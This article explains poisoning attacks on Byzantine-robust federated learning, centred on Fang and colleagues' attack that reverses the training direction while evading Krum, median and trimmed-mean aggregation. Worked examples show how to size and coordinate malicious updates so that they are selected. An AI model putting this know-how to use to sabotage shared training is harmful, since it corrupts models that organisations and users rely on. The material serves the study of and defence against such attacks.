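# Poisoning attacks on Byzantine-robust federated learning that push the model against its correct direction

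## Federated learning and the rules meant to withstand malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations holding them. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for mobile phones, whose photographs and typed text are useful for training but often too private to collect. Hospitals could also use it to train a shared model on patient records.

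The server cannot inspect the participants' data, so it cannot check how they arrived at the numbers they send. An attacker who controls some participants can therefore send numbers that spoil the model, which is called a poisoning attack. From 2017 onwards, researchers designed methods of combining contributions that limit what a malicious minority can do. Other researchers then found attacks on those methods, many of which push the model in the opposite direction from honest training while keeping the malicious contributions close enough to honest ones that the server includes them.

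### One round of training

In federated learning, the participants are called clients. In each round, as McMahan and colleagues describe it, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats this with the next batch. After one or more passes over its data, the client sends its version of the model back. The server averages the versions, weighting each client by its number of training examples, and uses the average as the global model for the next round.

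An update is the change a client proposes to the model, calculated as its new parameters minus the ones it received. The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine a round's updates into one change to the global model, in this case a weighted average. Papers express these updates in different forms. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) uses whole local models. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients, which the server multiplies by a step size and subtracts. A gradient of −3 with a step size of 0.1 is an update of +0.3, so an attack that raises the gradient lowers the update. The choice makes little difference. McMahan and colleagues showed that averaging gradients and averaging models are equivalent when each client takes one step, and Fang and colleagues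 note a similar equivalence for the robust rules they study.

Honest clients send different updates for two reasons. First, their data may be non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), as when each phone holds only one person's typing. Second, even clients whose data come from a common source each have their own sample. The honest spread is how much honest updates differ in a round. An attacker can hide malicious updates within this spread, and all the guarantees described below weaken as it grows.

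### What one client can do to an average

A Byzantine client may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and does not imply malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biased local datasets and deliberate attacks among the causes.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that if a rule adds up the clients' vectors with fixed non-zero weights, as averaging does, a single malicious client can control the result, whatever the other clients send. To make the result equal some vector U, the attacker subtracts the weighted sum of everyone else's vectors from U, divides by its own weight, and sends the resulting vector to the server.

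For example, suppose a model has a single parameter with a current global value of 0, and six honest clients send updates of −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3. These add up to 1.8, so their mean is 0.3 and the honest direction in this round is upwards. If one malicious client joins and wants the average of all seven updates to be −5, it sends 7 × (−5) − 1.8 = −36.8. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates cannot calculate this value, but can still pull the average far below zero. If three malicious clients each send −100, the average of all nine updates is about −33.

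A robust aggregation rule is designed to bound the influence of a Byzantine minority. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat one obvious candidate, which picks the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others because that update should lie in the middle. In the nine-client example, two malicious clients send −100, which pulls the mean of all nine values to almost exactly the −24.8 that the third sends. The server picks −24.8 because the update closest to the mean has the smallest total squared distance to the others.

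Another candidate rule searches every subset of n − f updates, where n is the number of clients in the round and f is the number of malicious ones, and uses the most tightly clustered subset. This resists remote values better, but the number of subsets grows very quickly. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which combines the two ideas. For each update, the server computes the squared Euclidean distance to every other update and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest distances to give a score. It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Distant updates don't affect an honest update's score, because enough honest updates lie closer to it to supply all n − f − 2 distances. The amount of computation is tolerable, growing with the square of the number of clients.

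In the nine-client example, the server scores each update against its 9 − 3 − 2 = 4 nearest neighbours. The honest updates, in order from −0.6 to 1.3, score 3.61, 1.61, 1.16, 1.42, 1.90 and 4.75. Each −100 scores about 19,840, because its four nearest neighbours are the other two −100s, at distance zero, and two honest updates about 100 away. The server picks the honest update 0.1, which has the lowest score, 1.16.

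Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so it tolerates just under half the clients. That condition is only part of the guarantee. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data independently from one distribution and that their gradients are right on average. They then prove that the expected output lies within a certain distance of the true gradient. The distance is the typical error of one honest gradient multiplied by a factor η, where

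η² = 2 × [n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

If this distance is smaller than the length of the true gradient, the output points on average less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, and training makes progress. The proof does not guarantee progress when the distance is larger.

For nine clients, three of them malicious, the factor η is about 11.2. The six honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.63, so the honest mean would have to exceed roughly 7 for the guarantee to apply, but it is 0.3. The error of a gradient falls with the square root of the batch size, so closing this gap would take batches more than 500 times as large. The convergence theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small relative to the noise, and the paper notes that Byzantine clients can use the noise in this region to bias the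 server's choice.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum uses more of them by computing the same scores and averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. In the example with m = 6, it averages the six honest updates and recovers their mean of 0.3 exactly. Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower form, in which the server runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats until it has m updates. They left the one-pass form as an open problem.

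Two of the later proofs concern an altered version of the rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a resilience bound for a Multi-Krum that counts n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original, which raises the tolerance to any f below n/2. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the same neighbour count and describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 bound. The extra neighbour can change the outcome. In the nine-client example, the winner becomes 0.4 instead of 0.1.

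Bareilles and colleagues add a sharper measure. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean by the variance of the honest updates. The robustness coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible inputs and choices of which n − f clients are honest. It needs no assumption about how clients obtain their data, so it suits non-IID clients better than the 2017 guarantee does. For 100 clients with 20 malicious ones, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between about 1.6 and 7.8, and that of Multi-Krum averaging 80 updates between about 1.3 and 4.4. The earlier bound for Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) is 8 in the same case.

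No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 1 when three of nine clients are malicious. In the worst case, any rule can therefore miss the honest mean by one standard deviation of the honest updates, which in the example is twice the honest mean. Limiting a rule's distance from the honest mean therefore does not necessarily limit the harm to training.

### The median and the trimmed mean

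Krum treats each update as a single point. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. Under the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter, averaging the middle two if the number of clients is even. Under the trimmed mean, the server removes a fixed number of the largest values and the same number of the smallest for each parameter, then averages the rest. With either rule, the combined update may differ from every client's update.

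If fewer than half the clients are malicious, the median of all clients' values always lies between two honest values. So does the trimmed mean, provided that the server cuts at least f values from each end. The server must therefore know an upper limit on f in advance to use the trimmed mean, but not to use the median.

The formal guarantees concern the error of the finished model. Let each client hold s examples and let α be the malicious share of clients. For strongly convex losses (error surfaces shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point), Yin and colleagues show that under the trimmed mean the distance from the best parameters is of the order

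α/√s + 1/√(ns),

leaving out logarithmic factors, when the server trims in proportion to α. The second term is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as more clients take part. The first is the price of the malicious clients, and recruiting more honest and malicious clients in the same proportion does nothing to reduce it. No algorithm can achieve a better order than this. The median has an additional term of 1/s, which matters when clients hold little data, but it needs milder assumptions about extreme gradients.

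Order-optimal error rates ignore constants. Fang and colleagues point out that a hundredfold larger error therefore has the same order, so a model can become useless while the theorem remains true. The median theorem is also weaker for large models. It holds only if three terms add up to less than one half: α, a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clients, and a smaller term for skewed gradients. A model with more parameters than there are clients will normally break this condition even if no client misbehaves. The simple two-layer network that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may not depend on dimension in the best possible way.

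The rules can still work where the theorems do not apply, and Yin and colleagues tested them experimentally. They divided the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits among 40 machines and made two of them (5%) train on false labels, replacing every digit y with 9 − y. Under plain averaging, a logistic regression model reached 88.0% test accuracy without the malicious machines and 76.8% with them. The median restored accuracy to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%. This is good evidence that the rules withstand corrupted data, but weaker evidence that they withstand an attacker who chooses the gradients directly, since nobody designed those two machines' gradients to get past a median.

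### Bulyan

Euclidean distance combines the differences across all parameters, so an attacker can change one parameter of a large model by a lot without moving the update unusually far from the honest ones. Suppose two honest updates to a model with a million parameters differ by 0.01 in each parameter. The distance between them is 10. A malicious update that copies one of them but shifts a single parameter by 10 is also at a distance of 10 from the one it copied, even though that shift is a thousand times the usual difference. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified this weakness in distance-based rules and introduced Bulyan to address it.

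Bulyan works in two steps. First, the server runs Krum repeatedly, each time removing the update it picks from the pool, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median. If a selected update has an extreme value for one parameter, the second step usually excludes that value. The guarantee therefore limits the deviation in each parameter separately, and it holds even against an attacker who knows everything.

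Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious clients than Krum. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients can be malicious. According to *A Little Is Enough* (2019), this is because every run of Krum must still have more than 2f updates to work with, and honest updates must form a majority of those that enter the second step. With three malicious clients, Bulyan needs at least 15 clients in all. The server would select nine of their updates and then average three values for each parameter. Bulyan is also slow, because the server runs Krum many times.

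For each rule, the table shows the maximum number of malicious clients out of 100 that its basic condition allows, and its output in the example where three of the nine clients send −100.

| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients in 100 | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | f = 0 | 0 | −33.1 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 48 | 0.1 |
| Multi-Krum, n − f − 1 neighbours, averaging n − f updates | 2f < n | 49 | 0.3 |
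| Coordinate-wise median | 2f < n | 49 | −0.2 |
| Trimmed mean, cutting f from each end | 2f < n | 49 | −0.23 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 24 | not defined for nine clients |

The median and the trimmed mean both stay inside the honest range of −0.6 to 1.3, as guaranteed. But a very simple attack has turned both negative, against the honest direction. Six widely scattered honest clients and three malicious ones are a hard case for any rule, though the example shows that staying inside the honest range gives little protection when honest clients disagree about the sign.

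### What the attacker controls and knows

Claims about attacks and defences mean little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker can do. Fang and colleagues set out one that covers most of the questions about the attacker's abilities.

The attacker controls fewer than half the clients, since with more it could easily manipulate the global model. It can compromise real devices or add fake ones. It can read everything on the clients it controls, including their data and code, and make them send any vector. In data poisoning, by contrast with this kind of model poisoning, the attacker only corrupts the training examples and the client then computes its update normally, as in the experiment with false digit labels. The clients can also collude. The attack that put −24.8 at the centre of the submitted values depends on collusion, and the proofs by Blanchard and colleagues and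 by Yin and colleagues allow for it.

A tolerance such as 2f + 2 < n applies to the clients in one round, and the server picks these clients at random. With ten clients per round, Krum tolerates three malicious ones. If 20% of a large population is malicious, about 12% of rounds will include four or more malicious clients. An attacker who controls a modest share of the population can therefore expect the guarantee to fail in some rounds.

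Attackers also differ in what they know about the other clients. An attacker with full knowledge sees the data and updates of every client, including honest ones. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only those of the clients it controls and has to estimate the rest. Proofs of robustness usually assume full knowledge, and rightly, because a guarantee should hold in the worst case. The assumption has a different meaning in attack experiments. Fang and colleagues use it to estimate an upper bound on the damage, but consider it of limited relevance in practice because federated learning spreads the data across clients.

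The attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule. A company might publish its rule to win trust. If it does not, the attacker can assume a rule and design updates against it. Fang and colleagues found that attacks built for one rule transfer to other rules to varying degrees.

An untargeted attack is meant to raise the model's error on test examples in general until the model is unusable, which a competitor might want. A targeted attack is meant to cause particular errors. The best-known kind is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally except when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Reversing the direction of training is a way to carry out an untargeted attack.

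Researchers often describe strong attacks as adaptive, which can mean two things. An attacker may tailor the updates to a rule, using the formula for Krum or the trimmed mean to work out which values will get through. An attacker may also re-optimise every round, recomputing the malicious updates from the current global model and whatever honest updates are visible. An attacker can do either without the other, for example by solving for a good value against the median once and sending it for the rest of training, or by measuring the honest spread every round and keeping the malicious updates within it without knowing the rule. In the strict sense, an attack is adaptive if the attacker optimises its updates against the defence in use, or against what it observes, and recomputes them as training proceeds. The three clients that always send −100 do neither. Fang and colleagues' attack does both,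 since the attacker solves a new optimisation problem each round against a rule that it knows or has assumed.

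## The attacker's objective: reversing the direction of training

The guarantees for Krum and similar rules limit how far the server's combined update can lie from the honest one. Training also needs the update to point in a direction that lowers the loss (the model's error on its training data). In the nine-client example, the median was −0.2 and the honest mean was 0.3. The gap of 0.5 is less than the honest updates' standard deviation of 0.63, so the median was close to the honest mean relative to their spread, but it had the opposite sign and moved the model backwards.

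### A test of direction

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) proposed judging aggregation rules by an inner product instead. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative if the angle is greater.

Let g be the true gradient, v the server's combination of the gradients it receives, and γ the step size. The server changes the parameters by −γv, and for a small step this changes the loss by about −γ⟨g, v⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. A positive inner product therefore lowers the loss and a negative one raises it. Under Xie and colleagues' criterion, a rule tolerates Byzantine clients if

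⟨g, E[v]⟩ ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the random batches that honest clients draw. One unlucky round doesn't break the criterion, since it concerns this average. It is also the same for gradients and updates, because reversing the sign of both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged.

In the simplest attack of this kind, every malicious client sends −ε times the honest mean, where ε is a positive number. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) works out the effect on a plain average. With f malicious clients among n, the server obtains the honest mean multiplied by

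1 − f(1 + ε)/n.

If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, ε = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7, which slows training without reversing it. Reversal starts when ε exceeds n/f − 1, which is 4 here, and ε = 100 gives a factor of −19.2. In the nine-client example the threshold is 2, so three malicious clients cancel the honest ones exactly by sending −0.6 each and reverse the average by sending −0.7. The lowest honest update was also −0.6, so the attacker only has to send values slightly outside the honest range. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker can also reverse the output of the median and Krum.

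They argue that a bounded distance is not enough to secure training, without claiming that the older guarantees are wrong. If the true gradient g is drawn as an arrow, the guarantee keeps the server's aggregate within a ball around the arrow's tip. When the ball's radius is shorter than the arrow, the aggregate cannot point against g. When the radius is twice the arrow's length, the ball contains −g, so the server can take a full step backwards without violating the guarantee.

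Earlier work had already used similar criteria. Blanchard and colleagues required a positive inner product in their definition of resilience, which is stricter than requiring a non-negative one, but their proof that Krum meets this requirement holds only where the radius is shorter than the gradient. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) used a negative inner product to show that averaging fails. It also showed that any rule that outputs one client's vector unchanged fails if the attacker can corrupt a different client's value for each parameter. Xie and colleagues made the sign of the inner product the attacker's target and looked for attacks in cases the older proofs don't cover.

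Meeting the criterion does not ensure progress either, since a combined gradient that is zero or at right angles to the true gradient also meets it. Steps of realistic size also incur a penalty that the small-step approximation omits. The descent bound in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) has a gain proportional to an inner product and a penalty that grows with the square of the step size, so a slightly positive inner product may not be enough. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) analyses an optimiser whose steps have length at most γ. Its inequality ensures progress only if the gradient is larger than twice the aggregation error plus Lγ/2, where L measures how quickly the gradient changes as the model's parameters change.

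### Why convergence helps the attacker

Suppose a model has one parameter x and its loss is x²/2, so the best value is 0 and the gradient equals x. Suppose also that the attacker can shift the server's combined gradient by up to 0.5. At x = 4 the combined gradient is at least 3.5, so the model moves towards 0 whatever the attacker does. At x = 0.3 the attacker can make the combined gradient −0.2, which moves the model away from 0. Training stalls about 0.5 from the best value, because closer than that the true gradient is smaller than the shift the attacker can make.

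The spread among honest clients' updates usually does not shrink as fast as the gradient. Near the best parameters, the examples that push a parameter up balance those that push it down across the whole dataset, but rarely within one small batch. Krum's convergence condition requires the gradient to exceed the noise multiplied by a constant, which is about 36 for 100 clients with 20 malicious. Xie and colleagues point out that this condition is therefore less likely to hold as training converges.

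The condition may fail well before convergence. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) reports the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 training steps at several batch sizes, and compares it with the limits for two robust rules, one of them Multi-Krum. These limits fall as the number of malicious clients grows, and an adversary can break a rule's guarantee when the measured ratio is above that rule's limit.

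A model that fits every training example perfectly would be an exception, because each example's gradient would also vanish. But *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* describes vanishing gradient noise as a non-standard assumption, so a general guarantee should not rely on it.

Failing the condition does not prove that an attack exists. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that researchers use it because they have no necessary one. The damage can also be mild, as in the example with loss x²/2, where the attacker only keeps the model about 0.5 from its best value. The attack matters more when the region of small gradients is wide enough to include poor models, and a constant of 36 makes that region wide.

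### Maximising the directed deviation

Making the inner product negative is a yes-or-no target. Fang and colleagues gave the attacker a quantity to maximise in every round, which they call the directed deviation:

maximise sᵀ(w − w′) over w′₁, …, w′_f,

where w = A(w₁, …, w_f, w_{f+1}, …, w_n) and w′ = A(w′₁, …, w′_f, w_{f+1}, …, w_n).

Clients here send whole models instead of updates, and the symbols have these meanings:

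- A is the aggregation rule, n the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones, numbered first.
- wᵢ is the model that client i would send if it trained honestly, and w′ᵢ is the model that malicious client i sends instead.
- w is the global model that the server would obtain without the attack, and w′ is the one it obtains under the attack.
- s is a list of signs, one for each parameter. Its entry sⱼ is 1 if parameter j would rise in this round without the attack, and −1 if it would fall.
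- sᵀ(w − w′) is the inner product of s with w − w′. For each parameter, it takes the difference between the two global models, multiplies it by the sign, and adds up the results.

Both global models start from the same parameters, so w − w′ equals the honest combined update u minus the attacked one u′, and the objective equals sᵀu − sᵀu′. The attacker cannot change sᵀu, which is the sum of the absolute sizes of the honest changes, so it tries to make sᵀu′ as negative as possible. The objective is 0 if the attack has no effect and sᵀu if the global model does not change. A value above sᵀu means that the parameters move, on balance, against their honest directions.

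A large directed deviation does not guarantee a negative inner product with the gradient. Suppose honest training would change three parameters by 1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the attack turns this into 0.9, −1 and −1. The directed deviation is 2.12, about twice the total honest change of 1.02, but the inner product of the two updates is still 0.88. If the honest update follows the true gradient, a small enough step therefore still lowers the loss. Fang and colleagues' objective counts equal shifts equally, regardless of how important each parameter is, whereas Xie and colleagues' criterion weights each shift by the gradient.

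Fang and colleagues do not argue explicitly for using signs alone, but their solutions show why it is convenient. Under the median and the trimmed mean, if honest training would raise a parameter, the attacker sends values below all the honest ones to push it down as far as possible, regardless of how much it would have risen. Against Krum, the attacker moves every parameter by the same amount λ against its sign, so the objective is a constant plus λ times the number of parameters, and the attacker has to search for only one number instead of a whole model. Signs are also easier to guess than sizes, which matters to an attacker who cannot see honest clients.

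### What the direction adds

Fang and colleagues first tried a simpler objective, the deviation goal, which ignores the honest direction and maximises the total absolute difference between w and w′. They compared the two objectives on a logistic regression model trained on MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and an attacker with full knowledge. The table gives the share of test images that the final model misclassified.

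| Rule | No attack | Undirected deviation | Directed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The directed attack lowered test accuracy by 40 percentage points against the trimmed mean and by 16 against the median. The undirected attack did no harm against either.

A likely explanation is how the undirected attacker chooses its values. For each parameter, it sends numbers above or below all the honest ones, whichever moves the result further, regardless of whether this helps or harms training. Over 500 rounds, many of these shifts should cancel out or even speed up training. A directed attacker opposes honest training in every round, so its small shifts accumulate.

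Krum behaves differently because it adopts a single client's model. When it picks a malicious one, the server loses all the honest training from that round. Fang and colleagues' undirected attack on Krum also subtracts the same positive amount from every parameter, so the shifts share a direction across rounds even though the attacker ignores the honest direction. Against Krum, the undirected attack did slightly better than the directed one, which can happen because directed deviation is only a proxy for the attacker's goal of a high error rate.

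### Estimating the honest direction

An attacker with partial knowledge has to estimate s from the clients it controls. In Fang and colleagues' attack, it first trains those clients honestly and averages the resulting models. If a parameter's average is higher than its value in the global model the server sent out, the attacker guesses that honest training would raise the parameter. Otherwise it guesses that honest training would lower it.

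In a test with a neural network on MNIST and the trimmed mean, this method gave the right sign for 72% of parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100. About a fifth of the clients were malicious, so the attacker averaged roughly 10 models in the first case and 20 in the second. Averaging more models removes more of the sampling noise. Fang and colleagues suggest this may be why their partial-knowledge attack on the median does more damage in larger federations with the same share of malicious clients.

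Comparing these percentages with the 50% expected from random guessing makes them look more impressive than they are, because the honest direction includes what the attacker's own clients would have contributed. Even if every update were independent, normally distributed noise, an attacker with a fifth of the clients would match the sign of a plain average about 65% of the time. The rise from 72% to 76% is more informative, because this overlap depends only on the malicious share, not on the size of the federation.

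Wrong guesses push parameters in the direction of honest training. With 76% of guesses right, 24% wrong, and shifts of equal size, the net push is about half that of an attacker who knows every sign. In the 100-client experiment, the network's error rate under the trimmed mean rose from 0.06 to 0.14 with partial knowledge and to 0.23 with full knowledge. Wrong signs account for only part of the gap between the two attacks, since the partial-knowledge attacker also has to guess the range of the honest values.

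### What the error bounds leave out

The trimmed mean's order-optimal error rate holds against any behaviour by the malicious clients, including the directed attack. Fang and colleagues chose logistic regression partly because the aggregation rules have theoretical guarantees for it. Their attack still raised the model's error rate under the trimmed mean from 0.12 to 0.52.

If MNIST's 60,000 training images are divided among 100 clients, each gets about 600. With a malicious share of 0.2, the bound's term for malicious clients is about 0.008 and its sampling term is about 0.004. These figures are small, but they omit constants that depend on the loss and the number of parameters. They also describe distance from the best parameters, and another unknown factor relates that distance to the share of misclassified images.

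However, the experiment does not cleanly test the constants, because the theorem by Yin and colleagues assumes that all clients draw their data from one distribution, while Fang and colleagues used non-IID data by default. Fang and colleagues also found that error rates under the trimmed mean and the median rise as the clients' data become less alike, with or without attacks. Some of the damage may therefore come from violating the theorem's assumption.

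Bounds that compare a rule's output with the honest spread can also hide their dependence on the number of parameters. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) traces the problem to a common definition of robustness that obscures this dependence, and to limits derived from examples with a single parameter. If honest updates to the network with 199,210 parameters have a standard deviation of only 0.001 in each parameter, their total spread is 0.001 × √199,210, or about 0.45. A rule that stays within one such spread of the honest mean can be off by 0.45, and an attacker would want all of that error to point against the gradient. The same paper proposes a broader definition that can measure spread along the single direction in which honest updates differ most, which may tighten the bounds by a factor of up to the square root of the number of parameters.

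### Comparison with poisoned training data

An attacker could also try to reverse training through data poisoning. Fang and colleagues compared their attack with back-gradient optimisation, which was then the strongest untargeted data poisoning attack on classifiers with more than two classes. Back-gradient optimisation alternates between training a model on the poisoned data and changing the poisoned examples so that even the best model trained on them has a high loss.

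The method was too slow for the full MNIST dataset, so Fang and colleagues used 6,000 images, spread over 100 clients, and a logistic regression model. They let the attacker see all the training data. Generating 240 poisoned examples took ten days on one GTX 1080Ti graphics processor. In ordinary centralised training, these examples raised the error rate from 0.10 to 0.16. For federated learning, they either put all 240 on one malicious client or split them randomly among 20.

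| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Poisoned data on one client | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Poisoned data over 20 clients | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Directed attack, partial knowledge | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Directed attack, full knowledge | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The poisoned data raised the error rate by at most 0.02 under the robust rules. Even when the attacker had only partial knowledge, the directed attack raised it by 0.06 to 0.62.

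The two attackers did not have comparable resources, though. When the poisoned examples were scattered, each malicious client trained on about 12 of them and roughly 60 clean ones. The poisoned examples were also optimised for centralised training, while the directed attack was designed for robust aggregation rules. Simpler data poisoning has a different weakness. An effective attack on the median needs all the malicious gradients on the side opposite the honest mean, but Xie and colleagues think that replacing each digit label y with 9 − y, as Yin and colleagues did, very likely produces gradients on both sides of the honest ones.

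Sending chosen updates is in principle at least as powerful as poisoning data, since a malicious client can always train on poisoned data and send the result. Conversely, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that an attacker can turn any gradient attack into data poisoning in certain personalised systems, where clients learn their own models alongside a shared one. The proof assumes that learning from enough honest data very probably gives a nearly correct model. As *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains, the attacker generates random inputs and labels them as the model it wants would. The resulting attacks succeeded against federated linear regression and classification. The weak results for back-gradient optimisation therefore do not show that data poisoning in general is harmless,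 although the proof does not cover the single shared model and robust rules that Fang and colleagues tested.

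## Getting a reversed update selected by Krum

Krum applies only the update with the lowest score, so an attacker whose update is selected determines how the global model changes in that round. In Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker searches for the update that moves the model as far as possible against its correct direction and is still selected.

### Reducing the attack to one number

The attacker's objective, sᵀ(w − w′), is hard to maximise directly against Krum because the attacker would have to choose f whole models at once, and a small change in any of them can change which client's model Krum selects. Fang and colleagues therefore make two simplifications, which they acknowledge may make the attack weaker than the best possible one.

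The first is to shift every parameter by the same amount against its honest direction:

w′₁ = w_Re − λs,

where w_Re is the global model that the server sent out at the start of the round, s is the list of honest signs and λ is a positive number. Fang and colleagues also tried subtracting λs from w, the model that Krum would have selected without an attack, but this did less damage. A small λ subtracted from w may only undo part of the honest progress, whereas any positive λ subtracted from w_Re is a step backwards.

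The second simplification is that the other f − 1 malicious clients send the same model as the first. Krum scores a model by adding up its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to other clients' models. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, that makes 78 distances. For the malicious model, 19 of these are zero, so it has to be close to only 59 honest models. Honest clients have no duplicates to lower their scores. But the malicious clients have to agree on a model in every round, which *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) considers impractical for an attacker who would need to coordinate hundreds of thousands of devices.

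The attacker now has to find only the largest λ for which Krum selects w_Re − λs when f clients send it.

### An upper limit and a halving search

Fang and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a limit that λ cannot exceed:

λ ≤ √(S / ((n − 2f − 1)d)) + R/√d.

Here d is the number of parameters, and R is the largest distance between any honest model and w_Re. To find S, the attacker scores each honest model against its n − f − 2 nearest honest neighbours and takes the lowest score.

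The proof has three steps:

1. If Krum selects the malicious model, its score is no higher than any honest model's. Malicious neighbours can only lower an honest model's score, since they count only if they are closer than the honest neighbours they displace. The malicious model's score is therefore at most S.
2. The supporters add nothing to that score, so it consists of n − 2f − 1 squared distances to honest models.
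3. The malicious model lies λ√d from w_Re, and every honest model lies within R of it. By the triangle inequality, the malicious model is at least λ√d − R from each honest model. If this is positive, the score is at least (n − 2f − 1)(λ√d − R)². Since the score is also at most S, rearranging gives the limit.

The limit is loose because it allows for honest models that lie in the same direction as the malicious one and as far out as possible. The limit also shrinks as the number of parameters grows. In a network with 199,210 parameters, a model at distance 1 from w_Re differs from it by only about 0.002 in each parameter.

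The attacker starts with λ at its upper limit and simulates Krum. If Krum does not select the malicious model, the attacker halves λ and tries again, stopping when Krum selects the model or when λ falls below 0.00001. If λ falls below that threshold, there may be no solution.

### A worked example

The six honest updates in the nine-client example are −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, and the current global value is 0. Their mean is 0.3, so the honest direction is upwards and the three malicious clients all send −λ. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, two of these distances are zero because the other two malicious updates are identical to it, so its score depends only on the two nearest honest updates.

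Among the honest updates, 0.1 has the lowest score, S = 1.16. The update furthest from 0 is 1.3, so R = 1.3. With n − 2f − 1 = 2 and d = 1, the limit is √(1.16/2) + 1.3, or about 2.06.

| λ | Malicious score | Lowest honest score | Krum's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 5.60 | 1.16, for 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.72, for −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.515 | 0.11 | 0.18, for −0.6 | −0.515 |

The third attempt succeeds, and the global value moves to −0.515 although the honest mean is +0.3. When the same three clients sent −100 in the earlier example, Krum returned 0.1.

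Halving stops at the first λ that passes, so it does not find the best one. Any value from 0.515 to just under 0.6 would also pass. The range of passing values also has gaps. At λ = 0.25, for example, Krum selects the honest update −0.2, because the three malicious updates are so close to it that its score falls below theirs. A search that assumes every value below a successful one also succeeds could therefore go wrong.

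The failed attempt at 1.03 moves the model further backwards than the successful one. The malicious updates are near neighbours of the honest outlier −0.6, so Krum selects that outlier instead of a malicious update. Fang and colleagues' search rejects this outcome because it requires Krum to select the malicious model itself. An attacker who checked Krum's output, regardless of which client sent it, would do slightly better here.

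Now suppose the honest updates are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5. The malicious score is (0.6 + λ)² + (0.8 + λ)², which exceeds 1 for every positive λ. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 each score at most 0.30, so Krum cannot select a reversed update. The theorem's limit is still about 1.89, but it only rules out larger values of λ and does not guarantee that any smaller one works. The attacker could slow training by sending 0.61 three times, which Krum would select, but Fang and colleagues' formula excludes updates that point forwards.

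The difference comes from how widely the honest updates are spread relative to their mean. In the first example, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the mean is 0.3, so a small reversed update falls among the honest ones. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.30 and the mean is 1.05, so even an update of zero would be an outlier.

### Why a small reversal can beat honest updates

With many parameters, a reversed update can have an advantage even without supporters. Suppose each honest update equals a common mean plus independent noise, and let V be the average squared distance from an honest update to that mean. Two honest updates differ by the noise of both, so their squared distance is about 2V. Now suppose a malicious update has no noise and lies at squared distance a from the mean. Its squared distance to each honest update is about a + V, so if a is less than V, it is closer to the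 honest updates than they are to one another.

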